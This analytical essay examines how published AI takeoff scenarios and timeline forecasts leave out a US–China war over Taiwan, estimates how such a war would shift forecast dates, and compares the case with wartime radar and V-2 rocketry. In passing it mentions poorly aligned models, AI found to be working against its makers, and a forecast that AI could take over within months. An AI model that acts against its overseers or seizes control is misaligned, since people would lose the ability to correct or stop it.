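One of AI 2027's authors replied that the outcome was plausible and that *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* was the best of the few alternative scenarios readers had offered. The author said it still fell short of the group's standard, mainly because it ends too soon, and asked for the years after 2027, including when AGI would arrive and how things would end for humanity. The objection is fair, because the new fabs would open in about 2031 and the race could then resume. Another reader argued that the two countries might build poorly aligned models (AI with goals its makers did not intend)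 by 2030 anyway, and that neither would be able to slow down and reassess. If so, the war would have postponed the danger by a few years and made it harder to avoid.

The same objection applies to Hot War and to Plan B in AI 2040. Open Frontier has the opposite gap, since it describes the world after a conflict but not the conflict itself. None of these four stories follows a war from its outbreak, through the rebuilding of the chip supply, to the AI that comes afterwards, which is what a forecaster would need to revise a predicted date.

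### The grades compared

Each row gives the highest grade that any scenario in the set receives.

| Scenarios | Highest grade | Where conflict appears | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Driver | Cyberattacks in the slowdown ending | Slow the Chinese project by 25%, then 40% |
| AI 2040 | Threat in the main plan; driver in Plan B | Plans to destroy data centres if the deal fails; American attacks on Chinese data centres and fabs | None in the main plan; Plan B delays China by tens of percent |
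| MAIM | Threat; driver if a state attacks | Sabotage of any bid for AI dominance | States hold back, or rivals disable their projects |
| GO-Science, five scenarios | Driver | Conflict in East Asia in Open Frontier | Progress slows after 2028 |
| Özcan and colleagues, five scenarios | Driver | Invasion or blockade of Taiwan in Arms Race | Loss of chip plants and data centres, or a negotiated pause |
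| RAND, eight scenarios | Not graded | – | – |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, five scenarios | Outcome, as a risk | "Hyperwar" between rivals with superintelligence | None before superintelligence |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, four scenarios | Threat; driver if a state attacks | Threat of Sabotage | Progress stays slow |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, one scenario | Driver | Invasion of Taiwan | Progress stalls for want of chips |

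The table makes conflict look more important than it is in most of these sets, because one scenario is enough to earn a set the top grade. GO-Science gets that grade for a couple of sentences in one of its five narratives. The drivers also differ in kind. Only Arms Race and *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* show an invasion that destroys chip production.

The sample is a small, deliberate selection of well-known English-language scenario sets from 2025 and 2026, chosen to cover a government, several think tanks and a research nonprofit, together with AI 2027, its successor and MAIM. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* was included because it contains a war, so it doesn't indicate how often authors write about one. The table can't be used to estimate what percentage of all takeoff scenarios include war.

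The sample also has no Chinese authors, who might describe a conflict over Taiwan quite differently. Several of the scenario sets were written before the war with Iran, and their authors might give conflict a larger role today. The grades don't distinguish between authors who considered a war and rejected it and authors who never thought of one.

### Role-played exercises

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys ways to explore AI's future, from novels to opinion polls, and considers workshops, scenarios and role-play perhaps the most promising. Experts who work within a single discipline tend to predict badly, partly because they see only some of the causes and miss feedback between them. The survey led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play leaders of states and AI companies.

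Games might produce more conflict than written scenarios because no single person controls all the sides. The story in AI 2027 depends on China holding back at least four times, and its writers only had to find that believable. In a game, someone playing a losing China would have to choose restraint each time, while other players did things a writer might never have thought of. Two players can also misunderstand each other and start a crisis that neither wanted, which is hard for one writer to invent because the writer knows what both sides intend.

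But games can also mislead. Players do not suffer the consequences of a war they start, so some may attack out of boredom or curiosity. Others may avoid war because it would end the game early or spoil a negotiation they were enjoying. Players will also lean towards research if the rules give detailed moves for it and only a vague one for invasion. The number of games that end in war therefore partly reflects how the games were designed.

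The choice of players is another problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on several years of Intelligence Rising, reports that most players come from the United States and Europe, and that many are much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The organisers are not sure that the more confident players are more accurate. Even Americans find it hard to switch quickly between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. This is a serious weakness in any game about Taiwan, where Beijing makes the most important decision. Written scenarios by Western authors have the same weakness, but in a game other players can at least challenge an implausible move.

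Over the years, players have also arrived knowing more about AI and its risks, and the organisers find that this directs play towards the harder problems of racing and coordination. If the number of wars differs between early and late games, the reason might therefore be better-informed players rather than a change in how dangerous the race is.

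## Why scenario authors leave war out

Few scenario authors have publicly explained why their stories contain no war. Those who have done so mostly say that their forecasts assume no catastrophe happens and current trends continue. Critics suspect other reasons, such as a belief among authors that any war would be fought over AI.

### What the authors assume

The clearest statement comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind AI 2027. It estimated when AI would outperform the best software engineers, "assuming no large-scale catastrophes happen", such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war. It also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down and that nothing would seriously disrupt supply chains. That last assumption excludes both a blockade of Taiwan and a war there. An "all-things-considered" version adjusted for geopolitics and the economy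 but gave no separate figure for war.

Forecasters have a good reason to set conditions like these. If Lifland and Jurkovic had factored the chance of war into their dates, a reader who disagreed with them about Taiwan could not have told what they thought about AI. But the dates are misleading when people repeat them without the conditions. The conditions are in a supplement to AI 2027, and Scott Alexander suspects in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that many readers never noticed the supplements.

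One of the people who wrote AI 2027 described it as "a conservative position where the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing", according to a review in Inference Magazine. On this view, the scenario is a sensible default partly because it stays peaceful. But a story without surprises can be less likely than it looks. If ten unrelated surprises each had a 7% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten would be only 48%. An invasion of Taiwan also might not seem insane to China's leaders. In AI 2027 itself, Chinese officials repeatedly propose one for strategic reasons.

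The trends in AI progress come from years when the United States and China were at peace and Taiwan kept supplying chips. Those years included a pandemic and the war in Ukraine, so there is some evidence that progress can continue through large shocks, but none about what would happen if Taiwan's chips were cut off.

The forecasters know that trends break. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. The group "wouldn't dream" of confidently extending its main trend for thirty years, though its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond. In a simple mathematical version of the rule, a trend that has lasted n years has an n/(n + m) chance of lasting m more. The compute used to train the largest models has grown rapidly since 2010, so n is 16, and the chance of a break is 11% within two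 years, 24% within five and 38% within ten. These figures cover breaks of every kind, including a collapse in investment or tight regulation.

### The case for estimating the risk

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the omission most directly. It calls building a model without outside shocks "perfectly reasonable", but asks forecasters to say clearly when they have done so and, if a shock is reasonably likely, ideally to estimate its probability. It also asks for separate forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive if a war broke out, because the existing discussions were more than two years old.

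According to the post, most AI forecasts assume that any conflict with China would be largely about AI. The author thinks China could well act over Taiwan for older reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously. Xi Jinping is in his seventies and may want to settle the question in his lifetime, and Chinese leaders may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken their position later. The author cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at about 22%, but considered that a bit high.

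The post's author had seen little sign of forecasters flagging the omission of war. This is slightly unfair to Lifland and Jurkovic, who flagged it at the top of their forecast but gave no probability for the events they had excluded. The post also criticises the AI Futures Project's later all-things-considered forecasts for not mentioning conflict, and that criticism is fairer. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median date for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of data.

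Kokotajlo replied to the post's claim about dates but did not discuss war. The author had written that the forecasters behind AI 2027 now expected takeoff in the 2030s, which Kokotajlo called a misleading conclusion to draw from the group's new model. The author apologised and said the claim came from a run with Lifland's settings, in which AI automates coding in 2031 and reaches superintelligence in 2034. The post now says that only some of the forecasters have medians in the 2030s. The author also accepted that a median in the early 2030s still leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, and advised anyone confident of takeoff before 2030 to give the argument less weight.

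Another reader doubted that the correction mattered, saying that Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave at most a 27% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2028, and less than 40% by January 2029. An invasion in early 2027 would therefore probably have come first on either forecast. A third reader objected that the post relied on a chip supply report from 2022. Since then, TSMC had opened a factory in Arizona and the United States had begun to secure other vulnerable supplies. Those changes affect how much damage a war would do, but not how likely it is.

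### How the length of a forecast changes the risk

According to the post, it was reasonable to ignore unrelated wars when many people expected takeoff in about 2027. A war is less likely to start in a shorter period. If a war serious enough to disrupt AI has a 5% chance of starting in any year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over two years, 23% over five and 40% over ten.

The 5% a year is an assumption and may be too high. Over ten years, it gives about the same risk as the rule of thumb gave for breaks of every kind. American and Chinese troops last fought each other in 1953, and if the peace since then is treated as the trend, the rule gives only a 12% chance that it will end within ten years. But the prediction market's odds for Taiwan were well above 5% a year.

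Forecasts have moved far in both directions since AI 2027 appeared. Even in 2025, its dates were earlier than some of its own forecasters expected. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives median dates for AI that outperforms the best coders of 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for the forecasting company FutureSearch. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put this milestone about five years later than the comparable version of its predecessor. The largest part of the change, about two years, came from expecting AI to contribute less to AI research before the milestone. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year.

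Kokotajlo still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later. But a longer timeline leaves more time in which a war could interrupt those events, so leaving war out, which was reasonable earlier in 2025, was harder to justify by the end of that year.

In February 2026 the evidence still pointed to a delay. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By April, however, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The forecasts became slightly shorter again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

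The largest change came in November, when METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their headline forecast applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

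Others shortened their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months. But not everyone has shortened their forecasts as much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put his median date for full automation at 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

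The table applies the same assumed risk, 5% a year, to several of these forecasts. The milestones differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Forecast | Milestone and date | Years ahead when published | Chance of war first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | 2.7 | 13% |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Superintelligence in 2034 | About 8 | 34% |
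| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2027 | 1.1 | 6% |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | 3–4 | 14–19% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation in 2040 | About 13 | 49% |

Anyone who accepts the November forecast can therefore leave out unrelated wars with little effect on the date, but someone who agrees with Erdil cannot, because a war would be about as likely as not before full automation. Surveys of academics have produced even later dates. In a 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and the chance of war by then would have been 71%. Many of those academics have probably changed their minds since.

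A median also doesn't show how uncertain each forecaster is. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. If the chance of war is 5% a year, the chance of a war before those dates is 7%, 28% and 95%. The slower AI progress is, the more likely a war is to slow it further, so leaving out war matters most for the later part of a forecaster's range.

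War is also less likely to disrupt short forecasts because companies keep the chips they already own. If a war took a year to slow AI noticeably, one that began in the final year of a forecast would come too late to matter. Excluding that year would lower the chance of a relevant war from 10% to 5% for a two-year forecast, but only from 40% to 37% for a ten-year one.

The effect on dates can be estimated in the same way. If a war would delay takeoff by four years, a 6% chance of war makes the average takeoff date about three months later, and a 23% chance makes it about eleven months later. Eleven months is more than half the adjustment that Lifland made for mistakes in the model and missing data, so a five-year forecast should include war among its adjustments. It should still give the two possible dates separately, because takeoff would come either on time or four years late, and a government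 that prepared for an eleven-month delay would be wrong in both cases.

### Why the yearly risk may rise

Assuming a constant 5% risk simplifies the arithmetic, but the risk could grow as AI improves, because a country about to lose the race has a reason to attack first. Alexander suggests that China might consider strikes on American data centres if the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. Fear of losing the race could also bring forward a war over Taiwan.

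If the chance of war were 5% in one year and 20% in the next, the risk over both years would be 24%, slightly more than over five years at a steady 5%. Over ten years, the risk would be 40% at a steady 5%, or 50% if the chance rose to 20% in the final year. A shorter timeline includes fewer quiet years but still includes the dangerous one.

The evidence that led to shorter forecasts in November 2026 could therefore also have raised the yearly risk of a war over Taiwan, depending on what Chinese leaders made of it. If they dismissed it, the risk would stay roughly the same. If they believed it, they might feel they had to act within a year, or they might become more interested in a deal. The risk could also fall if both governments learned to check on each other's AI projects.

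A war caused by the approach of superintelligence would often come too late to delay it much, which may be why authors are more willing to write about this kind of war than other wars. They treat it as a danger of AI and have less reason to account for it in their timelines.

### Reasons the authors have not given

The post's claim that forecasters expect any war to be over AI fits the AI Futures Project well. In AI 2027, Chinese officials consider invading Taiwan because the United States has more compute. The post gives another example, a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034 and only after American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But AI 2027 also allows for a war with other causes, since its footnote on the White House's priorities mentions a possible one in the Middle East. That war has no effect on the plot, which looks more like a decision to keep the story simple than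 a belief that such wars will not happen.

Scenario writers might also leave war out because they do not know whether it would speed AI up or slow it down. Alexander's best precedent for rapid automation comes from a war. Three years after the American government asked Ford for a bomber factory, the Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour. But most people who have considered a war over Taiwan expect it to delay AI. According to the post, a conflict there would almost certainly slow AI by cutting off compute, and a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave only an 18% chance that it would speed AI up. The post leaves much more doubt about which country would end up ahead, because China depends on Taiwanese chips too.

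Uncertainty about whether war would speed up or delay takeoff would be a poor reason to leave it out. If a war were as likely to bring takeoff forward by two years as to delay it by two, the average date would stay the same, but the range around it should be wider. Kokotajlo widened his range in both directions in December 2025, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. But the considerations he listed were about AI's abilities and how to measure them rather than war.

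Adding a war would also change much of a scenario's plot, as one reader who replied to the post found when trying to add an invasion of Taiwan to AI 2027. In this version, the American government would merge the leading companies early, before anyone had found signs that their AI was working against them. The United States and China might end up with similar amounts of compute, and neither would then have a lead to give up in exchange for safety. The slowdown ending depends on such a lead, so it might no longer be possible.

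In the discussion under the post, readers soon moved on to arguing about whether Taiwanese missiles could break the Three Gorges Dam and whether cheap drones had made tanks obsolete. An author who wanted to describe the war properly would have to answer questions like these, leaving less room for AI.

A set of scenarios has more room for war than a single story. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with 25 factors that might shape AI and wrote five scenarios, so it could give one to a conflict over Taiwan and still describe four peaceful futures. AI 2027 has only one beginning, so an early war would affect everything after it. This may be the best explanation for why AI 2027 leaves war out, but it doesn't justify sets of five or eight futures in which no war changes AI's progress.

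Lack of expertise is harder to establish as a reason for leaving war out. The AI 2027 team certainly knew more about AI than about war, since Kokotajlo had worked on policy at OpenAI. But Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so the team had experience in estimating uncertain events. Inference Magazine's reviewer called the scenario's picture of great powers "extremely unrealistic", because American officials celebrate a lead that should frighten them. The reviewer thinks real leaders would be more careful to preserve the balance of power, so better knowledge of international relations might have added negotiation and inspection to AI 2027 without adding more war.

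The post gives rough probabilities by starting from prediction markets, although its author admits to being neither a China expert nor an experienced forecaster. Scenario authors could do the same in a sentence or two, without writing a war into the plot.

Officials also have reason to be cautious because a ministry that published a detailed scenario of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might cause a diplomatic argument or appear to reveal its own plans. None of the governments discussed here has given this reason, but it could explain why GO-Science mentions a conflict in East Asia without naming the countries that fought. It would not explain why GO-Science's other four scenarios have no conflict that slows AI, since a war between unnamed countries could have gone into any of them.

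## Radar in the Second World War

Radar is probably the most obvious case of war speeding up a technology. By 1945 the United States had spent about $1.35 billion on equipment from a single radar laboratory that had not existed five years earlier. But radar also advanced quickly before the war, and peacetime rearmament accounts for some of the progress usually credited to the war.

Radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 100 microseconds comes from an object 15 km away. A narrower beam gives a more precise direction, and the beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 cm, an antenna 1 m across gives a beam about 6 degrees wide. At a wavelength of 1.5 m, the same beam would need a 15 m antenna, wider than the wingspan of a Spitfire. Shorter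 waves therefore allowed precise radar in aircraft and small ships, but they were hard to produce with enough power. The best American source of 10 cm waves produced about one watt.

### Radar before 1939

In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer detected ships by their radio reflections, but shipping lines did not buy his device. By the early 1930s Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan all had researchers working on radar, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015). Three of these countries reached similar results within months. American naval engineers detected an aircraft with pulsed radar in late 1934, at a range of one mile. The German navy watched a pulsed set detect a ship in May 1935, and British researchers received pulsed echoes from aircraft a month later, according to the Naval Historical Society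 of Australia.

By 1939 Britain had the best air defence, although Germany had the best radar sets. In January 1935 a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for ways to stop bombers. One idea was a death ray, but Robert Watson Watt, who ran a radio research laboratory, found that it would take far too much power. His staff, however, remembered an experiment in which an aircraft had reflected a radio beam. After a successful test in February, the Air Ministry provided £12,300. By September 1939 radar contracts came to £10 million, about 800 times as much, and Chain Home, a line of 18 radar stations, ran from the English Channel to the Scottish border.

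Chain Home used wavelengths of more than ten metres, and its equipment was crude by German standards. It stood out because of how Britain used the information. During two years of experiments at the Biggin Hill airfield, scientists and air force officers worked out how to discard contradictory reports, plot the bombers' course and direct fighters to meet them. By 1939 a report could pass from a radar station through headquarters to the fighter controllers in as little as four minutes.

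Britain had funded all this before any fighting began because it feared war. The war then led it to expand the network to 30 stations, plus 31 for detecting low-flying aircraft, by the summer of 1940. But the system that warned of German raids in the Battle of Britain had mostly been developed in peacetime.

### The cavity magnetron and the Tizard Mission

The war's largest technical contribution came from the University of Birmingham. The magnetron, a vacuum tube in which a magnetic field bends the path of electrons, dated from 1916, when an engineer at the American company General Electric was looking for a way around a rival's patents. In *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*, Brittain (1985) reports that researchers in at least 12 countries had studied it before 1939. Many of them wanted it for radio links, and a French team used one in 1935 to look for icebergs from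 the liner *Normandie*.

In 1939 the physicists John Randall and Henry Boot spent a few weeks at a British radar station, where they learned that radar urgently needed a stronger source of short waves. They began working on magnetrons in November and designed one from a copper block with six cavities around a central cathode. Electrons sweeping past the cavities made them resonate, much as air blown across a whistle makes a note, and the size of the cavities set the wavelength. On 21 February 1940 the magnetron produced about 400 watts at 9.8 cm. Engineers at a company laboratory in Wembley then made it compact enough to manufacture. By May a radar set with the new magnetron could detect a submarine's periscope seven miles away.

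The war may not have brought forward the invention of the cavity magnetron by much. Two Soviet engineers published a similar design in 1940, with an output of up to 300 watts at about 10 cm. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019) reports that French and Japanese researchers had also invented cavity magnetrons, but that nobody had pursued them. Britain, however, took its version from a first test to a working radar in three months.

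Even in Britain, the war nearly stopped this work. A radar veteran interviewed by Web of Stories recalled that in 1940, as German troops approached Paris, the head of British radar research was ordered from the highest level to divert all his staff. In an emergency, a government may sacrifice research that would take two years to produce results in order to get equipment it needs within months.

Britain also lacked the spare industrial capacity to exploit the magnetron fully. In September 1940 Tizard led a mission to the United States with a black trunk of military secrets. British officials had hesitated to share the design, fearing that it would reach German intelligence. According to MIT News, the mission's original goal was to mass-produce the magnetron in the United States.

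The United States had the factories but no powerful source of short waves. Its army had experimented with microwaves but gave up on them in 1936 because it could not generate enough power. On 6 October, Bell Telephone Laboratories found that the British magnetron delivered about five times the power of the tubes planned for a new American radar, at four times the frequency. Bell had made several copies by mid-November.

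### The Radiation Laboratory

In June 1940 President Roosevelt had approved a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. On the advice of Tizard's colleagues, the committee founded a central radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The founders named it the Radiation Laboratory to mislead outsiders, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later inherited many of the earlier laboratory's staff and methods. The name suggested nuclear physics, which seemed too immature to affect the war.

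| Date | Staff | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| November 1940 | About 20 scientists | First group meeting |
| January 1941 | About 30 physicists | A set on an MIT roof receives echoes from the Boston skyline |
| Early 1942 | About 500 | The army orders 1,256 radars that aim anti-aircraft guns |
| End of 1942 | Over 1,000 | Five of its sets have become the first microwave ground radars in combat |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | About 150 radar systems developed |

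The laboratory's first contract was for $455,000. In 1945 it was spending close to $4 million a month, an annual rate about 100 times the value of that contract. It cost about $100 million in total, and the equipment it designed accounted for 48% of American spending on radar during the war.

The United States was at peace for the laboratory's first year. The war in Europe was enough to get the laboratory started, but its director half expected it to close in 1942, and most of its growth came after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

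Several advantages helped the physicists move quickly, though few of them were radar engineers. They began with a working magnetron and a short list of military needs, headed by a radar for night fighters. Combat also showed what worked. In January 1941 British night fighters flew 198 sorties for each German aircraft they shot down. Better radar on the ground and in the air, along with new tactics, soon reduced that to 47.

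Lack of money rarely delayed the laboratory. MIT paid the early bills until federal funds arrived, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. promised up to $500,000 for salaries, though the laboratory never needed his money. Staff could order instruments with a signature, whereas a university department would have debated the purchase. A separate workshop built new designs by hand so that troops could use them months before factories delivered theirs.

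Besides the magnetron, the alliance brought American factories that were out of German range. Britain had ordered 4,000 submarine-hunting radars in the spring of 1940, but German bombing and the demand for night-fighter sets delayed them. In July 1941 a British scientist arrived with instructions to turn the laboratory towards hunting submarines, which had become a greater danger than night bombers.

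These advantages occurred together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A comparison within Britain suggests that close work between scientists and officers was one of the important ones. The War Office, which ran the army, discouraged such contact. Its early radars for anti-aircraft guns were poor, and nobody had worked out how to connect them to the guns. The air force, facing the same enemy, did much better by bringing scientists into its operations.

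### Why Germany and Japan fell behind

In January 1939 Germany officially decided to concentrate on longer wavelengths, because it was short of technical staff and had no powerful microwave source. This was a reasonable choice at the time, since the American army had made the same one for much the same reason, though the Office of the Secretary of Defense study treats it as a critical mistake. The Americans later had an ally who could give them a magnetron. The veteran interviewed by Web of Stories also recalled hearing from a German in the 1970s that Hitler had ordered engineers to disregard the device. That is a second-hand memory from decades later, and the shortages explain the 1939 decision without it.

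Other German mistakes are harder to excuse. The navy hid its air-warning radar from the air force until 1938, then tried to stop the manufacturer from supplying it. Early successes convinced commanders that they were ahead and did not need dramatic improvements. German leaders planned to attack, so they were less interested than Britain in a warning system. Until February 1944 German air defence had no central control, and German fighters and anti-aircraft guns sometimes fired on their own side.

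Germany captured a magnetron in February 1943, when it shot down a British bomber near Rotterdam. Some 3,000 scientific staff studied wrecked bombers for Allied technology, and within six months they had a copy of the radar ready to test. But Germany's first night-fighter radar with a magnetron didn't enter service until April 1945, and only about 25 were used. By contrast, the US Army had ordered its 1,256 gun-aiming radars within 18 months of Bell's first test. The comparison is rough because the two countries were building different equipment at different stages of the war, but it suggests that copying the magnetron was much easier than producing radar in quantity. By late 1944 Germany had nearly closed the technical gap but no longer had enough aircraft to carry its best sets.

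Japan began with more expertise in magnetrons than most countries. Its researchers published at least 35 papers on them between 1935 and 1940, and in 1939 its navy detected ships 5 km away with a radar that used a 10 cm wavelength. But the army and navy ran separate programmes and shared little. Naval leaders worried that radar would reveal their ships' positions, and ordered a crash programme only in August 1941, after hearing how Britain had used radar to surprise an Italian fleet at night. Secrecy rules barred the civilian scientists who designed naval radar from the ships that carried it.

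Hidetsugu Yagi, a Japanese professor, invented a directional antenna in 1926 that Britain and the United States later used in their early airborne radars. Japanese engineers learned how useful it was for radar only in 1942, from British equipment captured in Singapore. Japan had been at war with China since 1937, so being at war was not enough to make it apply the antenna to radar. Its commanders also had to see radar as the answer to an urgent problem, as Britain's did when they looked for a defence against bombers.

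### What radar left behind and what it displaced

After the war the laboratory published its results in 28 volumes, which became standard works in electronics. Its designs led to marine radar and air traffic control, and microwaves provided more than 200 times as many radio channels as had existed before. Research on crystal detectors for radar helped lead to modern semiconductors. Edward Purcell's Nobel Prize-winning research on nuclear magnetic resonance, the basis of MRI scanners, also grew out of his radar work. Electronics patenting in the county around MIT rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and in 1960 was still ten times its prewar level.

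Much of this depended on people diverted from other work. The laboratory recruited from 69 academic institutions, and its physicists left their teaching and their research on particle accelerators. Papers on magnetrons stopped appearing in 1940 because of wartime secrecy. Civilian microwave links already existed in the 1930s, including a 1931 telephone connection across the English Channel, so the war probably delayed some commercial uses for several years before it helped them.

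The laboratory also put a great deal of effort into work that came too late to affect the war. Project Cadillac, an airborne radar to protect ships from low-flying attackers, took about 20% of technical staff time at its peak in 1945. It led to the airborne warning aircraft that air forces use today.

### How AI compares

Money made a huge difference to radar because radar had so little of it in 1940. AI companies are already well funded. The Radiation Laboratory cost about $1.4 billion in today's money over the whole war, and Anthropic spent nearly seven times that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If capital spending on AI is about to pass $1 trillion a year, increasing it a hundredfold, as happened with the laboratory's funding, would take most of the world's economic output. A wartime government could still pay for AI projects that investors consider too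 risky, but it could not increase total AI funding as steeply as radar's grew.

AI companies have working systems and strong commercial reasons to improve them. A war would add military needs, which might change what the companies build more than how fast they progress. In 1940, radar's users could describe the equipment they wanted, but there is no agreed design for superintelligence.

War could make a bigger difference by forcing rivals to share secrets. When British and American officials compared their radars in 1940, they found that two of their long-wave sets used the same frequency and had important features in common. Sharing those designs gained them little, but the magnetron was valuable because only one side had it. If one AI company had a much better training method, a government could order it to tell the others, who might be able to use it within weeks, though the gain would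 be small if they had already found it themselves.

The greatest difference between radar and AI is in production. During the war a maker of car locks learned to produce radar parts, and a car manufacturer built antenna mounts. Phone makers could not start producing high-bandwidth memory in the same way, and existing fabs are slow to expand. American radar factories were also an ocean away from the fighting. The Tizard Mission carried Britain's most valuable radar technology across the Atlantic in a trunk, but nobody could evacuate TSMC's fabs from Taiwan. Radar is therefore a better guide to a war that does not disrupt East Asia's factories than to one over Taiwan.

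## Rocketry from the V-2 to the Cold War

The physicists who built wartime radar set out to meet a military need, but several of the engineers behind the German V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, wanted to travel in space. The German army began paying for their rockets in 1932 and eventually fired them at cities. After the war, rockets based on the same technology carried nuclear warheads, and then satellites and astronauts.

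The same rocket could serve both the army and the engineers because a missile and a space launcher do nearly the same job. A ballistic missile burns its fuel at the start of its flight and then coasts, so its range depends mainly on the speed it reaches. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the maximum range is v²/g, where v is that speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). The V-2's top speed of 1.6 km/s gives a range of about 260 km, close to the 270 km that the army had asked for. A missile needs roughly 7 km/s to reach another continent, and at 7.8 km/s it can stay in orbit.

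### Amateurs and the German army

In 1926 the American physicist Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket. Liquid fuel gives more speed and range than solid fuel but is much harder to handle. Goddard was so secretive that his work had less influence than its early date suggests, according to Air & Space magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry*. In Germany, rocketry was briefly a public craze, and enthusiasts drove rocket cars, flew rocket aircraft and formed clubs. Wernher von Braun, who while at school had read the pioneer Hermann Oberth's 1923 book on space travel, became the best engineer in a Berlin club and launched several liquid-fuel rockets between 1930 and 1932.

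The army's interest came from Karl Becker, an artillery officer who had worked on the Paris Gun. In 1918 this gun fired about 320 shells into Paris from 80 miles away, to little effect. Becker thought a rocket could carry a much bigger warhead further. In 1932 he hired von Braun, then aged 20, and the army arranged for him to write a secret doctoral thesis on liquid-fuel rockets.

Hitler took power a few months later, and rearmament gave the programme almost unlimited money. In 1936 the army settled on a missile with twice the Paris Gun's range and a one-tonne warhead. A research centre opened the next year at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, and eventually employed about 6,000 people. Becker and his subordinates also used the new police state to suppress the amateur clubs, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

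All this happened in peacetime, like most of the work on Britain's air defence. Army money changed what the engineers built, but not entirely what they wanted. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun and three others, apparently because they had said at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that their main task was to build a spaceship.

### From the first flight to mass production

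When war broke out in September 1939, the army brought the V-2's target date forward from 1943 to September 1941. Two months later, Hitler cut Peenemünde's steel allowance by two-thirds. Michael Neufeld, a curator at the US National Air and Space Museum, used the army's records to check the claim in German memoirs that Hitler had delayed the V-2 until it was too late to matter. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, he estimates that the disputes over priority delayed the missile by a few months at most. Competition between the many projects with top priority may have added a few more.

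Most of the delay came from the engineering, which was much harder than expected. The rush probably made some of it worse. For example, the engineers didn't have time to replace a stopgap engine that used 18 small fuel injectors instead of one large one.

The programme's head, Walter Dornberger, defended its budget by warning his superiors of a race, telling them that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all working hard on long-range rockets. By 1943 Hitler was worried about an American missile attack. Neufeld found that neither man had good intelligence to support this. The American army gave General Electric a contract for missile research only in 1944, after learning how large the German programme was.

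The first two V-2 launches, in June and August 1942, failed. On 3 October a V-2 flew 190 km, and by the end of December Hitler had approved mass production. He had earlier said that Germany would need hundreds of thousands of missiles a year. Planners calculated that this would take all of the country's aircraft production capacity, and they eventually settled on 5,000 a year without telling him. In June 1943 the V-2 received priority over every other weapon.

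### The raid on Peenemünde

On the night of 17 August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde to kill the engineers and disrupt the project. They killed about 180 Germans and at least 500 forced labourers. According to *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (Neufeld, 2020), the raid was only a partial success. Von Braun and most of the other leading engineers survived.

Peenemünde's assembly line was almost ready to start when the raid came. Hitler then ordered production moved underground, and the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, sent prisoners to turn a mine near Nordhausen into a factory called the Mittelwerk. Germany fired its first V-2s at Paris and London on 8 September 1944, almost 13 months after the raid.

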